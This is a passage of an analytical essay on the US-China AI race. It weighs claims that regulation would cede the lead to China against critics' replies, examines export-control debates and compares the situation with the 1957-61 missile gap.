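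Some US officials have argued for putting speed ahead of caution in AI. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth said the risks of moving too slowly outweighed those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not fully follow human intentions. Vice President JD Vance warned that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved" to Chinese AI. Senator Ted Cruz, who called hearings on the subject in 2025, argued that the US should beat China by out-innovating it, without European-style rules. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) reports that he put beating China ahead of regulation.

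Campaigners against particular laws have used the same reasoning. In 2024, a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI". The bill would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. A year later, supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI laws argued that Congress had to pass it to avoid losing to China. The House approved the ban in May 2025, but it did not become law.

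How much a rule would cost depends partly on the size of the lead. Suppose a rule slows American progress by a fixed fraction while China continues at its old pace:

time until the lead is gone = lead in months ÷ fraction by which progress slows

The two estimates of the lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro in the spring of 2026 were 2.2 and 8 months. If a rule slowed progress by a tenth, the lead would last 22 months on the first estimate and 80 months, or more than six years, on the second. A rule that delayed each release by a month without slowing research would shorten the lead by one month in total. A complete halt would end the lead in 2.2 or 8 months. The choice of estimate therefore affects how long the lead would last, and an opponent of a modest testing rule would need to show both that the lead is small and that the rule would slow research substantially.

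The calculation also assumes that China's progress does not depend on America's. If Chinese developers learn a good deal from American releases, as Arbel and Tokson argue, a slowdown in the United States would also slow China, and the lead would last longer.

### Replies from the critics

Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this way of thinking the "Regulation Sacrifice." He accepts its goal of national security but argues that it fails because it depends on three assumptions: that a technological lead lasts, that regulation seriously slows innovation, and that racing without safeguards makes a country safer.

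He argues against the first by citing a fall in the gap between American and Chinese models from nine to two percent in thirteen months. Those percentages come from Stanford HAI's 2025 report and a leaderboard that uses Elo ratings, so the gap is better expressed as a chance of winning. The narrowing is still real. If the top rating was about 1,250, the better model's chance of winning a comparison fell from about 66 to 54 percent.

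Abiri's evidence on the second point is weaker. He compares AI with cars, where he thinks environmental standards helped create Tesla and the Chinese carmaker BYD, and he notes that companies have reported benefits from well-designed governance. But we may learn little from exhaust rules about the effects of a rule that makes a developer wait before training its next model. However, those who say that safety rules would give China the lead seldom estimate the delay either.

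Abiri argues that fewer safeguards would make cyberattacks, disinformation and biological weapons easier for everyone, including America's rivals. That claim does not depend on which country leads in AI.

A small lead can thus support opposite policies. OpenAI told the White House in March 2025 that DeepSeek showed the American lead was "not wide and is narrowing", and argued for faster building and lighter rules. Abiri uses a narrowing lead to argue that it is not worth giving up safety for an advantage of a few months. The disagreement is over whether such an advantage could be decisive, which counts of papers and comparisons of today's models cannot settle. If AI can give one country lasting dominance, a short lead at the right moment is worth a great deal, but it is worth much less if a rival can copy each advance within months.

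The best argument for a decisive lead relies on AI that improves itself, which would let the leading country pull further ahead. Arbel and Tokson doubt that this would last, because research tends to have diminishing returns, and electricity and hardware would limit growth. To show China's strength in energy, they write that it added more generating capacity in 2024 than the entire US grid has. This overstates a real advantage, since the official Chinese figure was about 430 gigawatts, roughly a third of American capacity.

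Other critics think the race narrative is dangerous in itself. *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018) distinguished the risks of race rhetoric from those of an actual race. It warned that both could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governance or raise the risk of conflict, and it looked for ways to describe AI development that would encourage cooperation. An essay in *Foreign Affairs* (2019) argued that belief in a race would cause a rush to deploy unsafe systems, and that this was a greater danger than falling behind.

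Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject in 2025 with *The Most Dangerous Fiction*, which argues that the story of a US-China race to decisive advantage distorts reality and could bring about the race it describes. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a similar argument at length. According to that argument, a race needs at least two competitors trying to win, the existing race to AGI is mainly between American companies, and many of those who promote the Chinese threat stand to gain from it.

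An article in Transformer documents such interests in detail, drawing on a study its author produced with Ó hÉigeartaigh and others. OpenAI's submission on the AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times and connected it to every proposal, including looser copyright rules for training data. In 2025, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched a political fund that raised over $100 million to support candidates who favour the industry's agenda. But a claim can be true even if a company profits from it. Transformer also discloses that its own main funder supported think tanks that shaped Biden's China policy, so financial ties exist on more than one side.

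Evidence about China's aims is more useful than rankings for judging whether the US and China are racing to AGI. Transformer reports that Beijing has made no concerted effort to centralize control of the country's computing power, which a state project to reach AGI would probably require. Several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, say they are pursuing AGI, but they have far less money than their American rivals. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) also conclude in *Against racing to AGI* that the two countries are not yet in such a race, though they think the rhetoric has moved in that direction.

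### Would the advice change if the ranking reversed?

A reader can test whether a recommendation depends on a ranking by asking whether it would still follow if the ranking were reversed.

| Recommendation | Ranking behind it | If the ranking were reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Spend $40 billion on AI research (Schmidt and Work) | China is a near equal and may pass the US | The same, with more urgency |
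| Remove rules that slow developers (White House, Cruz) | The US must win or stay ahead | The same, in order to catch up |
| Deny China advanced chips (Amodei, Gorman) | The US and its allies lead in chips | It would no longer work |
| Sell American chips widely (Sacks) | The US leads in chips | Few buyers would want them |
| Regulate AI like other technologies (Abiri, Arbel and Tokson) | Leads are small and brief | The same |

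Research spending and deregulation have support from both people who say the United States is behind in AI and people who say its lead is narrow. ITIF's *China May Soon Be the Top AI Innovator in the World* (2024), a typical example, puts China behind but catching up and calls for a national AI strategy. The think tank could have justified the same strategy by putting China in front. A large and secure US lead would weaken the case for such policies, so the size of the gap matters more than which country is ahead.

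The critics' advice does not depend on the ranking either. Arbel and Tokson want the government to weigh costs and benefits as it does for medicines or chemicals, whichever country leads. A policy can be right even if it does not depend on the ranking, since research funding, for example, may be worthwhile for its own sake. But then the ranking is not a reason for the policy, and a better measurement would not affect the case for it.

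The case for export controls depends on a ranking of chipmaking, because the controls work only if China needs chips it cannot make for itself. That ranking is much more lopsided than the ranking of models. In Fox Business' *China closes gap in AI model development*, Sacks says the American lead grows as you move from models down to hardware. In chip manufacturing, he puts the Taiwanese company TSMC several years ahead of SMIC, its Chinese equivalent. He counts TSMC as part of the Western side, though a strict count by country would give that lead to Taiwan.

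People who agree on the ranking in chips have still chosen opposite policies because they define winning differently. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes how Biden officials moved from a general worry about the misuse of advanced AI to a plan to slow China down, with sweeping export controls from October 2022. If winning means reaching AGI first, selling China chips helps a competitor. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September 2025 that such sales were "mortgaging our future as a country".

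Sacks defines winning as a world that runs on American technology, and by that standard chip sales to China add to the American lead. At the event where Amodei spoke, Lisa Su, head of the chipmaker AMD, accepted controls on the most advanced chips but also saw an opportunity to spread American technology abroad. Amodei and Su each favoured a policy that would help their own company, since Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and AMD wants to sell to them. A better index of national AI strength would not resolve their disagreement.

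### Rivalry without a reliable ranking

The rivalry can be real even if the rankings are flawed. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, criticises Washington's strategy as incomplete but accepts that the competition and its risks are real. Arbel and Tokson likewise think an American lead is worth having. There is also direct evidence of rivalry that does not depend on rankings. Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models to train their own. The company would have reason to guard against that regardless of China's rank in AI papers.

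Bad measurement may make the rivalry more dangerous. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments can reach different conclusions about who is stronger. In a crisis, both might expect to win a war, or one might attack first because it feared that its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. They add a third danger, that hurried developers could lose control of AI more capable than people. They recommend that the United States improve safety, alone and with others, and avoid provoking China into a race it does not yet seem determined to run.

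The missile gap of 1957 to 1961 shows how a real rivalry can produce a false ranking. After the Soviet Union tested a long-range missile and launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957, many Americans feared that it would soon have far more intercontinental missiles than the United States. In August 1958, US intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 in 1960 and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. By September 1961, satellite photographs had helped lower the estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number was about four, while the United States had several dozen missiles.

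The US Air Force, which stood to receive many of the new weapons, had given some of the highest estimates of Soviet missile numbers. Kennedy's government went ahead with a large expansion even after the ranking reversed, and by 1967 the United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The supposed Soviet lead was evidently not essential to the decision. Officials had other reasons for building the missiles, such as wanting a force that could survive a first strike.

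AI differs from the missile gap in several ways. Missiles are similar objects that a satellite can photograph, so better intelligence could settle who had more. Many counts in AI are already roughly correct, and people disagree about which of them matters. The Soviet lead did not exist, whereas China's lead in papers is real and its best models are close to the American ones on several tests. Anyone can also download and test many of those models, which Americans could not do with Soviet missiles.
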